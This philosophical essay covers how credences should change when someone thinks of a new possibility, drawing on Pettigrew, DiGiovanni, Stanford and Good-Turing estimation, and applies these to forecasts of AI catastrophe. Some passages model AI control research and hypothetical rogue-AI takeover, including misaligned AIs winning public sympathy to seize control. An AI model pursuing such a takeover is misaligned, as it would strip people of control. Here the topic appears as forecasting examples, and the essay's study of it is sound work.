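Philosophers defend conditionalisation with intuitions about examples, and they have also shown that people who violate it lose money or accuracy avoidably. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, takes six of these arguments and works out what each would require when awareness grows and no new evidence comes in. The arguments form three pairs, each with a betting version and an accuracy version. Accuracy means closeness to the truth, so a credence of 1 in something true, or 0 in something false, is perfectly accurate. The accuracy versions use measures on which anyone with coherent credences expects her own to be more accurate than any alternative.

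One pair of arguments compares plans, which specify the credences a person will adopt after each thing she might learn. Peter Brown showed in 1976 that planning to conditionalise has the highest expected payoff whatever decision comes afterwards, and Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed in 2006 that it has the highest expected accuracy. Both calculations require each possibility on the forecaster's list to determine what she will learn, and so which credences the plan would give her. But stagnation, managed transition and takeover do not determine which new idea her colleague will bring up. She can't calculate the expected value of any plan, so neither argument favours one plan over another. Pettigrew calls this result Anything Goes.

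One could do the calculation for her by extending her old credences to cover the ways her awareness might grow. Under every such extension, the calculation would favor keeping all her old credences. Pettigrew replies that this assumes her old credences should still decide the matter, which is the point in dispute.

The next two arguments consider old and new credences together. They support the Weak Reflection Principle, which requires a person's old credences to be a weighted average of the new ones that her plan might give her. If they are not, she is open to a Dutch book in the style of David Lewis, in which she accepts some bets now and others later that together lose money whatever happens. R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew have given an accuracy argument for the same principle.

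The principle allows very odd plans. Suppose you give 1/2 to your friend Jan being on the political left and 1/2 to her being on the right. You plan to lower your credence in "left" to 5/12 if you think of dividing the left into socialists and communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you think of dividing the right into social and fiscal conservatives. Neither thought is a reason to change your credence, but the two planned credences average to 1/2, so the principle permits the plan. The principle also doesn't constrain how anyone actually changes their credences, because any change is part of some plan that balances it with a different change in another case.

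In the last pair, which develops an argument by Dmitri Gallow (2019), a person adopts the new credences with the best expected performance, calculated from her old credences and ignoring possibilities that her evidence has ruled out. If a discovery only splits an old possibility, her evidence has ruled nothing out, so her old credences have the best expected performance and she must keep all of them. Pettigrew calls this norm Conservatism. If the discovery adds a possibility, her old credences no longer cover every case and can't be used to calculate an expected value, so again there is no constraint on her new credences.

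| What the argument assesses | When an old outcome splits | When a new outcome appears |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, by their expected payoff or accuracy | Anything Goes | Anything Goes |
| Old and possible new credences together | Weak Reflection Principle | Weak Reflection Principle |
| New credences, by the expectations of the old | Conservatism | Anything Goes |

Pettigrew thinks Conservatism is too strict. Jan may be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and you give 1/3 to each because you have no reason to favour any one of them. You then learn that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals, a mainly German school of free-market thought. He thinks you might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four views, which raises "liberal" from 1/3 to 1/2. Your reason would be that you had been dividing your credence equally among the positions you knew, and now you know of four.

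This example is less convincing than Mahtani's, because the same reasoning would have raised the probability of "conservative" to 1/2 if you had heard about two kinds of conservative first. This is the bias that Yudkowsky warned his traders about. Pettigrew considers the objection that the two kinds of liberal are only subcategories. He answers that in politics, whether people treat a group as a category or a subcategory is little evidence of how many people belong to it. That is fair, but it is also a reason to distrust dividing probability equally among whatever categories come to mind.

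### When the old credences stop counting

Pettigrew argues that the strict norms bind people only some of the time, which would make the disagreement matter less. In Gallow's argument, a person uses her old credences to decide which new ones to adopt. She has reason to do so as long as she still sees the world through the old ones. A new possibility can make her stop trusting them, because she may realise that she formed them from an incomplete list of possibilities. Pettigrew compares this with a first encounter with a sceptical hypothesis, such as the suggestion that the world began five minutes ago, which can unsettle all of someone's beliefs at once. Most discoveries are much less disruptive. If you realise that Jan might be a leftist, you may rethink her politics, but not your estimate of how many white rhinos are left in the wild.

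New evidence can also unsettle people's old credences, but Pettigrew expects this to happen less often than with new ideas, because people have usually considered in advance that they might receive the evidence. They cannot consider a specific new idea before they have it.

He also says that old credences typically lose their authority when a person sees that she would not have arrived at them had she known of the new possibility from the start. The forecaster can ask herself whether this is true of her own credences. If she reached 0.2 for takeover by dividing probability among the outcomes she could think of, a longer list would have given her a different figure, but if she reached it by studying how AI systems behave, the figure might have been the same.

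But on Pettigrew's account this only describes what happens to people. He thinks no norm determines when old credences should keep their authority. So a forecaster who dislikes the figure of 0.28 could stop trusting her old credences and choose others that give a lower total. If the new ones also fit her evidence, he would have no general ground for calling her irrational. That seems too lenient, since one can reasonably ask her which of her earlier reasons the discovery undermined.

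One of Pettigrew's betting examples shows that she does have to change something. Her old credences made 30, 50 and 20 dollars fair prices for tickets that pay 100 dollars if there is stagnation, a managed transition or a takeover, respectively. Buying all three costs her 100 dollars, and she gets 100 back if any of the three happens. If people gradually lose control, the fourth outcome, she gets nothing back. She isn't certain to lose money, so this is a weaker complaint than an ordinary Dutch book, but she has accepted a possible loss with no possible gain. Once she gives the fourth outcome some credence, her three prices must add up to less than 100 dollars, and any of the ways of reducing them would fix the problem.

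### What remains of coherence over time

If these arguments are right, coherence at one time places the same demands on the forecaster as before, but coherence over time places far fewer on her than it does in ordinary learning. An unexplained change still makes her forecasts worse in one sense. Suppose she gives rain tomorrow a credence of 0.2 in the morning and 0.4 in the afternoon, having learned nothing in between. If we measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth, her total inaccuracy would have been lower had she held 0.3 all day, whether or not it rains.

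| | Total inaccuracy of 0.2, then 0.4 | Total inaccuracy of 0.3 both times |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
| It stays dry | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |

Pettigrew accepts the arithmetic but denies that it makes the change irrational. By the afternoon, you have already spent the morning at 0.2, so you can no longer hold 0.3 all day. You can keep 0.2 or move to 0.4, which will be more accurate if it rains and less accurate if it doesn't. Likewise, after her colleague speaks, the forecaster cannot go back and adopt credences that would have suited both lists.

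Some philosophers hold that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. On their view, the forecaster should adopt whatever credences her evidence now supports over the four outcomes, regardless of her earlier ones. This answers the question in principle, but nobody has a method for finding the uniquely correct credences about advanced AI.

Constraints do apply when a person can foresee the direction of the change. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that unexpected awareness growth can have radical and unpredictable effects on beliefs, but that the effects of anticipating it are quite predictable. Pettigrew's Weak Reflection Principle illustrates this. Suppose the forecaster's credence in catastrophe is 0.2, and she is disposed to raise it after every discovery she might make. No weighted average of figures above 0.2 can equal 0.2, so she violates the principle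 and is open to a sure loss. She can avoid this by raising her credence now, before she knows what the next discovery will be, or by becoming disposed to lower it after some discoveries.

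## The view that unconceived outcomes leave some judgements indeterminate

Those who think no general rule governs awareness growth still let the forecaster settle on definite credences, case by case. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that on some questions the forecaster should reach no verdict. He asks whether one action has better consequences than another, counting everyone it affects, however distant in space or time. He concludes that nobody currently has reason, on these grounds, to prefer any action to any other, including doing nothing.

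This view combines two claims. The first is that unconceived outcomes make some probabilities and values imprecise, so a range describes a person's opinion better than a single number does. The second is that these ranges are too wide to show which action is better. Someone can accept the first claim and still rank the actions.

### The three premises

DiGiovanni first made his case in a four-part series, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates it as three premises:

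- **Normative.** To prefer A to B because of their total consequences, it isn't enough that A seems good. You must in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value (the sum of the values of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability).
- **Conceptual.** If your grasp of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds for expecting your idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it. You shouldn't force yourself to make a best guess.
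- **Empirical.** Everyone's grasp of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

He adds that someone who accepts the argument still has other reasons to act, such as to avoid lying or to be compassionate, but can't justify a career in AI safety by its total consequences.

He uses "unawareness" to cover both unconceived possibilities and those a person has thought of only in outline. For example, "misaligned superintelligent AI takes over" could mean that the AI turns the reachable universe into paperclips, or that it leaves people 1 per cent of it. Anyone comparing total consequences has to put a value on the difference between these scenarios, even though the same familiar description covers both.

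### Why he distrusts best guesses

DiGiovanni has no objection to people taking aspirin for headaches without listing every way it could harm them, because they understand roughly how the drug works and similar decisions have rarely gone badly wrong. He thinks neither reason applies to an action's effects on the development of superintelligence, or on a civilisation that has spread through space.

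Lewis, a critic DiGiovanni quotes, points out that skilled forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, and concludes that similar guesses about which actions are better deserve some trust. DiGiovanni replies that the considerations nobody has thought of may differ in kind from the familiar ones, while geopolitical surprises are mostly variations on known themes. So he counts the forecasters' record as weak evidence and thinks nobody can say how to weigh it against the reasons to distrust such guesses.

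Much of his evidence that these reasons are serious comes from past discoveries that reversed a verdict. In the *AMA*, an online question session in July 2026, he suggested that the clearest case might be campaigns to make people eat less beef. These looked good for animals until campaigners considered that people might switch to smaller animals, so that more animals would suffer for the same amount of meat. He also cites Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's example of medieval altruists, who might have spread Christianity by force and would not have thought of the benefits of science. Because such reversals have happened repeatedly, he expects more of them.

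A participant answered that he had known about the beef problem since his early days in effective altruism, probably from a 2007 post. On his account, people misjudged a known risk. He added that effective altruists today mostly discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016. DiGiovanni replied that people had been only coarsely aware of such risks, and gave them too little weight because they had not worked out the specific causes. His reply is plausible, but it makes the example evidence that people handle vague possibilities badly, rather than evidence that many possibilities remain unconceived.

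### Unawareness-inclusive expected value

DiGiovanni does not rest his case on distrust of intuition alone. He also builds a model, unawareness-inclusive expected value (UEV), to see whether explicit calculation could rank actions where intuition can't:

1. List the outcomes you have thought of and add a catch-all.
2. Represent each entry by several more specific scenarios, such as the two versions of AI takeover above.
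3. Give each scenario a value. Then choose a set of probability distributions over the scenarios, not just one. One distribution might give the paperclip scenario 0.8 of the probability of takeover and the 1 per cent scenario 0.2, and another might do the reverse.
4. Calculate the action's expected value under each distribution. Its UEV is the whole set of results.

In symbols, with P as the set of distributions and v as the value of a scenario:

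UEV(action) = { sum over scenarios of p(scenario given action) × v(scenario), for each p in P }

Action A is better than action B if and only if A has the higher expected value under every distribution in P. If A has the higher expected value under some distributions and the lower under others, the two are incomparable. This differs from being equally good, because a small improvement to one of two equally good actions makes it the better one, while a small improvement to one of two incomparable actions usually leaves them incomparable.

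Each distribution in P satisfies the probability axioms, so following the model doesn't require anyone to be incoherent at one time. The difficulty is deciding which distributions belong in P. DiGiovanni's informal rule in the *AMA* is to set credences much as an ordinary Bayesian would, but to include all the candidates whenever choosing one seems arbitrary.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons why that leaves P very wide, one of which is the catch-all. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of digital minds (AI systems that may have feelings) and then learns that the campaign could help misaligned AIs win public sympathy and take over. To conditionalise on this discovery, and so work out whether to be more pessimistic about whatever else she has missed, she would need to know how likely she was to make it under each possible content of the catch-all. Salmon found the same difficulty with ordinary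 evidence, but here the evidence is that a person thought of something. People also don't think of possibilities at random. He suggests that a bias towards action might bring to mind hypotheses that favour intervening, while some kinds of risk aversion might do the opposite.

The other reason is that even an exhaustive classification would be coarse. She could try to replace the catch-all with one, sorting futures by features such as how hard it is to detect sentience and how much the public sympathises with AIs. But ten yes-or-no features already give 1,024 categories, and each still contains many futures she hasn't pictured.

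A common reply is that unforeseen benefits and harms cancel out in expectation, because nobody has reason to expect more of one than of the other. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consequence should change your view of the remaining ones, which breaks the symmetry. This is incomplete as an argument about today's credences, because a fair coin deserves even odds now even though the odds will change once you see how it lands. His better argument is that the many discoveries people have already made suggest biases in several directions, and nobody knows how to add these up. When Robi Rahman objected that information about the bias should lead to a corrected estimate, DiGiovanni said that an update of unclear direction is different from no update.

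### The application to AI control

His worked example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. He supposes that the future will settle into one of four states: rule by AIs that have disempowered people ("rogue"), rule by relatively benevolent humans, rule by relatively malevolent humans, or "other", which includes disasters that prevent anyone on Earth from colonising space. The net effect of the research is the change it makes to each state's probability, multiplied by that state's value and summed over the four.

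He gives a range for each quantity. The research might lower the probability of the rogue state by as much as 0.02, or raise it by as much as 0.01 by making AI companies complacent. On the scale in his example, a rogue future is worth between 0 and 1, a benevolent human one between 0.2 and 2, and "other" between −0.2 and 1.5. Three pairs of calculations using values within such ranges show how the sign of the result can flip.

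| What differs within the pair | Favourable case | Net effect | Unfavourable case | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a benevolent human future, with a rogue one worth 0.7 | 2.0 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Change in the probability of the rogue state, with an opposite change in "other" | −0.005 | +0.0005 | +0.005 | −0.0045 |
| Where 0.002 of probability goes when it leaves the rogue state | All to benevolent humans | +0.0010 | 0.0004 to benevolent humans, 0.0016 to "other" | −0.0003 |

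DiGiovanni says that he made the numbers up and that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The calculations therefore show how indeterminacy would arise, but the conclusion depends on the wide ranges, which the model can't justify. In the top row, with everything else fixed, the research has a positive effect if a benevolent human future is worth more than 1.42. A reader with good reasons to put that value at 1.5 or above would get a determinate answer. DiGiovanni would reply that nobody has such reasons, because human and AI rulers might differ in ways we haven't considered, such as how long they reflect before fixing their values.

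### Imprecise probabilities without indeterminate comparisons

The model also shows how much his two claims differ. Suppose the forecaster can only say that her credence in takeover lies between 0.1 and 0.4. If takeover is worse than the alternatives, a safety measure that cuts its probability by a tenth, whatever that probability is, and has no other effects is better than nothing under every distribution. The comparison is therefore determinate even though her credence is imprecise.

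DiGiovanni notes that his argument does not depend on imprecise credences in the listed hypotheses. A forecaster could assign takeover a probability of exactly 0.2 and still be unable to say how bad it would be, because she can't weigh the paperclip scenario against the milder one. So unawareness makes comparisons indeterminate only if the missing details could change the result in either direction.

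### The critiques of August 2026

The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) ran from 17 to 23 August, alongside an essay competition. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition drew 76 essays and that the judges declined to award an extra prize of up to 50,000 dollars because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. The judges' decision is weak evidence for the argument, because the three judges were DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton, who had supplied key steps of DiGiovanni's reasoning, and Andreas Mogensen, who had defended a related view.

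Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, asks where the line falls between adequate and inadequate awareness. In his story, a train passes through a series of choices. The first is whether to press a button that is certain to end humanity, and most passengers agree that one shouldn't, assuming extinction would be bad. Later stops include preventing a nuclear first strike and persuading the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously. Actions at later stops could backfire in more ways. For example, survivors of a nuclear war might guard better against the next one, and work on nuclear risk might draw attention away from AI. One passenger always gets off well before the first realistic choice but can't say exactly where she should.

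DiGiovanni had already proposed a threshold, in reply to Richard Ngo's point that people are also unaware of things in simple decisions. He says awareness is too coarse when the comparison between two actions depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He accepts that people with far more evidence and better theories could compare some actions. He also says that arguments about a specific pair of actions could defeat his claim, though he sets a high burden of proof.

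A blurred line doesn't refute him, just as the lack of an exact number of grains doesn't show that there are no heaps. But his conclusion covers every pair of actions that people now face, so a single convincing exception would refute it as stated. Buhler doesn't offer one, and he says his criticism doesn't affect the intended version of the argument.

Other critics argue that you can judge what a better-informed evaluator would say without a full list of consequences, just as mathematicians can often sense that a conjecture is true before they can prove it. DiGiovanni agrees that you don't need a list, and that you need only expect, not know, that your idealised self would favour A. But he objects that intuitions about total consequences have never been tested, whereas mathematicians can check their hunches against proofs and counterexamples. His objection seems right to me for the far future,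 but less persuasive for effects that people will be able to observe within a few years.

Elliott Thornley's winning essay uses the model to argue against the conclusion. Suppose there are two distributions. Action A is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, B is worth 0 and 10, and C is worth 4 under both. No action beats another under both distributions. But tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 5 under both, so it beats C. If real choices include actions like C, some preferences are justified. In the judges' comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, Clifton calls the argument neat but doubts that people can identify such actions in practice. He also gives little weight to an action being best under one distribution, since it may be terrible under another.

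Magnus Vinding objected that a single probability distribution that disagrees with the rest can make an otherwise clear verdict indeterminate. He proposed degrees of preference, based on the distance between the midpoints of the two actions' ranges. Clifton liked the idea but thought the edges of the ranges were too fuzzy to measure.

### Whether one can ignore consequences beyond a horizon

*The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* (2026) accepts that nobody can estimate the total consequences of a choice and recommends deciding on the foreseeable ones alone. It adapts Nicholas Maxwell's answer to the problem of induction. Nobody can prove that the world is orderly, but inquiry can succeed only if it is, so we may as well assume order. Likewise, unforeseeable consequences matter but can't guide a choice, so an impartial person should act on the foreseeable ones.

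DiGiovanni had objected to a similar proposal because people can group effects in many ways. You might be confident that a donation to a malaria charity saves lives and have no idea about its other effects. But you could equally pick out a possible future with vast numbers of happy people, say that the donation makes it less likely by raising the risk of extinction, and claim ignorance about everything else. The first grouping favours donating and the second counts against it. The essay replies that nobody can put a usable probability on that possible future, so it lies beyond the horizon.

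This resolves his example but not the general problem. A commenter on the essay described a programme that reduces meat consumption, whose expected effect is good for farmed animals, bad for wild animals, and indeterminate overall. The effects on farmed and wild animals both lie inside the horizon, and the argument does not determine which to set aside.

The other essay in joint second place, published under the name Impartial Partially, tries to solve this by considering how each choice affects each individual and ignoring those for whom the effect is unclear. DiGiovanni said the essay moved him towards this version, but he still doubts it would guide action, because a malaria donation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and neither effect clearly outweighs the other.

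Limiting the horizon is a sensible way to choose, but it replaces the original aim. Someone who does this chooses what is best for the people and animals whose fate she can foresee, knowing that her choice might do harm overall. DiGiovanni treats this as a possible successor to impartial altruism and notes that it would favour near-term causes.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

The argument is much weaker for a forecast such as "there will be an AI catastrophe this century". Unlisted routes to catastrophe make that probability imprecise, but a forecast concerns only whether an event happens, so it doesn't require a value for every way the event could happen.

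Probabilities are also bounded, while the value of the future may not be. If an unlisted outcome has a probability of 0.01, including it can change the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.01. But if the outcome is worth a thousand times as much as the best listed future, or is bad on the same scale, including it raises or lowers the expected value of the future by ten times the value of that best future. Leaving it out could therefore barely affect the forecast but reverse a ranking by total value.

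One participant in the *AMA* granted that people can justify probabilities for events that are likely to happen soon. He also granted that the risk from wholly unconceived things might in some cases be small enough to ignore over the next 10 to 50 years, but not over the far future. A century of advanced AI falls between these two timescales.

A forecaster may be able to say that the chance of catastrophe is between 0.1 and 0.3 without knowing whether a given safety project would lower it. Indeterminacy is harder to avoid in this second judgement, even in the near term. DiGiovanni's range of −0.02 to +0.01 for AI control concerns this kind of effect, and DiGiovanni denies that focusing on near-term events solves the problem, since nobody has experience of shaping them. But researchers could gather evidence about near-term effects, for example by checking whether companies that adopt control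 measures relax other precautions, which they cannot do for the value of the universe in a million years.

DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods by comparing their accuracy in fields where people often discover considerations that overturn earlier views with their accuracy in fields where this rarely happens. A method that stayed accurate in the first kind of field would deserve more trust in forecasts about AI.

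## How much probability unconceived possibilities deserve

The probability axioms do not determine how much probability a forecaster should give her catch-all. Romanovskiy would not assign it a number, but a forecaster who wants one can draw on evidence from the history of science, statistical methods for estimating what a sample has missed, and experiments in which people judged incomplete lists.

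### Theories that nobody had thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford uses the history of science to criticize eliminative inference, in which scientists list the competing theories in a field, find evidence against all but one, and conclude that the survivor is probably true. This inference is reliable only if the list included every serious competitor. The forecaster reasoned the same way when she learned that stagnation was false and divided its probability between managed transition and takeover.

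Stanford argues that scientists' lists usually leave out serious competitors. As Ruhmkorff (2011) explains in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford means that at any given time there is probably a theory that nobody has thought of, that scientists would take seriously if they thought of it, and that fits the available evidence at least as well as their best theory. Once someone thinks of that theory, another one is probably still missing. Stanford counts a past alternative as serious because later scientists accepted it, and he sets aside far-fetched possibilities, such as a demon deceiving everyone.

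Stanford's main examples come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Charles Darwin's theory of pangenesis held that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and grow into the matching parts of the offspring. On this theory, the parents' features directly cause the child's. Darwin didn't consider that parent and child might resemble each other because inherited material shaped them both. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford treats this common cause as the crucial idea that Darwin missed. Francis Galton and August Weismann missed other ideas about heredity. Weismann, for example, did not conceive of a process that would leave a full copy of the hereditary information in specialised cells.

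*What you don't know can't hurt you* (Chakravartty, 2007) describes the argument as a combination of two older ones. One is that several theories can fit the same data. The other, the pessimistic induction, is that scientists have abandoned many successful theories and so will probably abandon today's.

Stanford concludes that people should use the best theories about remote parts of nature without believing them. This implies a large probability for the catch-all, "other". If exactly one unconceived rival fits the evidence as well as the accepted theory and was equally plausible to begin with, each deserves half of the probability, so "other" should have 0.5. With two such rivals, it should have two-thirds.

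### What the critics dispute

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith replied in 2008 that Stanford's evidence concerns individuals. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each missed something that other scientists found fairly soon. Ruhmkorff adds that the examples cover only about 25 years, a period when far fewer people worked on heredity than do now. A large community with more time may find what any one member would miss.

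The AI forecaster missed an outcome that her colleague already knew. Her "other" entry has to cover outcomes like that one as well as those nobody has conceived, so it should be larger than the whole field's. She can reduce the difference by reading other people's lists.

Stanford argues that the space of serious theories seems to have no clear boundary, so even a community with unlimited time might not exhaust it. Ruhmkorff objects that Stanford's historical evidence doesn't establish this. Scientists' failure to notice alternatives doesn't show how many alternatives exist, just as people's failure to notice tigers doesn't show that there is usually a tiger nearby.

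Ruhmkorff also finds a bias in Stanford's sample, because all three of the theories that Stanford studies in detail turned out to be wrong. Ruhmkorff grants that when scientists replace a theory, the new theory is usually one that nobody had thought of when they accepted the old one, and seldom one they had already rejected. But this means that most abandoned theories would fit Stanford's pattern even if scientists rarely abandoned theories.

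Suppose scientists accepted 100 theories and later replaced 20, 19 of them with theories nobody had thought of when the originals were accepted. A historian who studies only those 20 will find that previously unconceived theories replaced 95 per cent of them, although the rate for all 100 is 19 per cent. The historian can't simply use 19 per cent either, because scientists may yet replace some of the other 80. Ruhmkorff accepts that this leaves an asymmetry, since abandoned theories count against scientists while current ones can't safely count in their favour.

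Stanford could reply that he chose biology because he expected missed alternatives to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. Ruhmkorff considers whether this makes the three cases a fair sample of past science. If it does, he says, the argument depends on how many past theories proved false, so it may just be the pessimistic induction.

*Presume It Not* (2017) re-examines the work on heredity and disputes how much biologists relied on elimination, arguing that they have long known the dangers of accepting the best available explanation. If so, the history shows that experts can allow for explanations they haven't thought of without writing down a catch-all. But AI forecasters who publish percentages that sum to 100 over a short list of specific outcomes leave no probability for anything else.

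### From theories to outcomes

Darwin was wrong about the mechanism of heredity, but anyone who relied on his theory would still have expected children to resemble their parents. Unlike a theory, an outcome on a forecaster's list only has to describe what happens, without explaining how. She could be wrong about every detail of how AI systems would seize control and still be right that they will.

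Stanford's history is therefore stronger evidence about routes than about outcomes. It gives the forecaster some reason to expect that AI's actual course will differ from every detailed scenario anyone has written, but much less reason to think the result will fit none of her broad categories. She could even make her list complete by definition, with only two entries, "people stay in control" and "people lose control". This would leave nothing for a catch-all, but the unconceived routes would then fall inside the two entries, and she would still have to estimate how much they add to each. A probability for "other" means little unless the forecaster also says how broad her named entries are.

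Another difference helps her. People can often check whether a past list of outcomes contained what happened, whereas no one can be sure that a current scientific theory will never be replaced. Suppose a researcher collected 40 old lists of the possible effects of a new technology, choosing them without knowing how things turned out, and found that 6 had left out the effect that mattered most. This would give a first estimate of 0.15, without the asymmetry in Stanford's evidence.

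The researcher would have to include cases in which nothing unforeseen mattered. Iceland's hydropower plant is memorable because the climate turned out to matter so much, while people rarely discuss power plants whose builders thought of everything relevant. The reversals DiGiovanni cites have the same weakness, since people are more likely to remember a discovery that overturned a verdict than years in which nothing did.

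### When a search finds nothing

A long search that finds no new possibilities can also be evidence that few are missing. Defenders of string theory, for example, have argued that decades of work have produced no other theory that does the same job. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger ask when failing to find an alternative supports the existing theory.

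They treat the number of rival theories as an unknown quantity about which scientists can have credences. They prove that a failed search raises the probability of the existing theory under roughly these conditions:

- Scientists are unsure how many rivals exist.
- The fewer rivals there are, the more probable it is that a search will fail and that the existing theory is correct.
- The failure bears on the theory only through what it reveals about the number of rivals.
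- How hard the search is doesn't depend on how many rivals there are.

The proof shows only that the probability rises, and the increase can be tiny. Suppose a scientist gives 0.5 to there being no rivals and 0.5 to there being several. The search is certain to fail if there are no rivals, but it is also likely to fail if there are several and they are hard to find.

| Chance that the search fails if rivals exist | Credence that there are none, after it fails |
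|---|---|
| 0.1 (rivals are easy to find) | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 (rivals are hard to find) | 0.53 |

The middle row also fits a scientist who thinks the easy and hard cases are equally likely. Failing to find a rival raises this scientist's credence that rivals are hard to find from 0.50 to 0.63, so part of what looked like support for the theory is evidence that the problem is difficult. The history Stanford describes belongs in the left-hand column of the table. If people regularly fail to find rivals that exist, they learn little from a failed search.

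In the AI case, people who look for new outcomes find them. The forecaster's colleague added one in a single conversation, and other people keep describing more. By the same reasoning, these finds give her a reason to raise the probability of "other". Suppose she had given a probability of 0.3 to her list missing many important outcomes and 0.7 to its missing few. If a short conversation had a 0.5 chance of turning up a missing outcome in the first case and 0.05 in the second, her colleague's addition should raise her probability that many are missing to about 0.81.

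A forecaster should check that the outcomes added to the list are new. People who write about AI risk have a reason to present a variation on takeover as a new outcome, and adding such variations is no evidence that the list was missing anything. The forecaster should also consider who searched. Ten years without a new outcome would be stronger evidence that the list is nearly complete if economists, soldiers and historians had all looked than if one small group had kept rereading its own scenarios.

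### Counting what has turned up only once

Biologists who sample an area's insects want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a species they haven't yet caught. Alan Turing developed a method for such problems while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If 12 species turned up once each among 100 insects, the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is about 0.12.

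This works if the order of the catches makes no difference. A 101st insect would then be as likely as any of the first 100 to be the only one of its species in the catch. The chance that its species is new therefore equals the expected share of one-of-a-kind insects among all 101, and the share among the first 100 is a good estimate of that.

The biologists don't need to know how many species exist or what the missing ones look like. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can judge a catch-all without knowing its contents. But an estimate of 0.12 could mean one fairly common species that they happened to miss, or thousands of very rare ones. And if every species had turned up at least twice, the estimate would be 0, although few biologists would be certain that they would never find a new one.

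### A rule for expecting novelty

Good-Turing is an estimate from data, not a full set of credences. The statistician Sandy Zabell, in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), asked how a Bayesian could hold credences about species whose existence she doesn't suspect. The simplest rule in this tradition gives the following chance that the next observation is of a new type after n observations:

θ / (θ + n)

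The positive number θ measures how much novelty she expected at the start. The larger it is, the longer she goes on expecting new types.

| Observations so far (n) | Chance of a new type if θ = 1 | Chance of a new type if θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Augustus De Morgan's rule of 1838, probably the oldest explicit one, is the version in which θ is 1.

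The simple rule has an odd feature. It gives the same chance of novelty after 100 observations of one type as after 100 observations of 100 types. A later version, which Zabell characterised in 1997, avoids this by adding a number α, at least 0 and less than 1, and the number of types seen so far, k:

(αk + θ) / (n + θ)

With α at 0.5, θ at 1 and 100 observations, the chance that the next observation is a new type is about 0.03 for someone who has seen 5 types and about 0.31 for someone who has seen 60.

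Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, works out which betting behaviour corresponds to these rules. Someone who has never heard of an okapi can't bet on seeing one, but she can bet that the third animal she sees will be the same kind as the first. Schipper therefore has her assign credences to patterns of repetition. Three observations can form five patterns: all three alike, all three different, or two alike and one different, which can happen in three ways.

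His central assumption, partition exchangeability, is that patterns with the same shape are equally probable. For example, "the first two match and the third differs" is as probable as "the last two match and the first differs." He also assumes that the price a person would pay for a bet on a new type depends only on how many observations she has made and how many types she has seen, and that the price she would pay for a bet on a known type depends only on the number of observations and how often that type has appeared. If she thinks every pattern possible and maximises expected utility, these assumptions lead to the rule with α and θ.

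Her numbers can then be worked out from her bets. Suppose she follows the simple rule and values money in proportion to the amount. If 80 dollars is her fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the second observation differs from the first, then θ / (θ + 1) is 0.8, so θ is 4. After 100 observations, whatever they were, her credence that the next one will be of a new type must be 4/104, or about 0.04.

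These rules avoid several of the difficulties with awareness growth. A person's credences cover the patterns from the start, so she can revise them by ordinary conditionalisation and remain coherent over time. The rules also satisfy reverse Bayesianism, because a new type lowers the probabilities of the known ones in proportion. (Schipper shows that partition exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee this.) They also give a reply to Earman's worry about using up the catch-all, because each discovery is evidence that more are coming. With α at 0.5, θ at 1, and 30 types seen in 100 observations, the chance that the next observation is a new type is 0.158. If it is new, the chance for the following observation rises to 0.162, and if it is a repeat, the chance falls to 0.157.

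### Whether AI incidents resemble insects in a net

All these methods assume some form of exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. Schipper justifies this on the grounds that each observation comes from a similar procedure. An insect survey can roughly meet that condition if the biologists keep using the same traps in the same season.

The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new type as the share of past observations whose type has occurred only once. It assumes that all the observations come from the same distribution, but records of AI incidents don't, because AI systems change. Suppose someone has sorted 100 incidents into types, and 12 of those types occurred once, so the estimated probability that the next incident will be of a new type is 0.12. Suppose also that the first 50 incidents involved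 chatbots, the last 50 involved systems that act on their own, and the two groups had no types in common. If 2 of the one-off types came from the first group and 10 from the second, the separate estimates are 0.04 and 0.20. The next incident will probably involve the newer systems, so 0.20 is the better estimate, though it too will be out of date once companies release a different kind of system.

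The estimate also depends on how finely the person sorts the incidents. "An AI system deceived someone" could be one type or be split into twenty. The estimate approaches 1 if the categories are so fine that nearly every incident is the only one of its type, and it approaches 0 if there are only a few broad categories. AI incidents have no agreed classification like the one biologists largely share for species.

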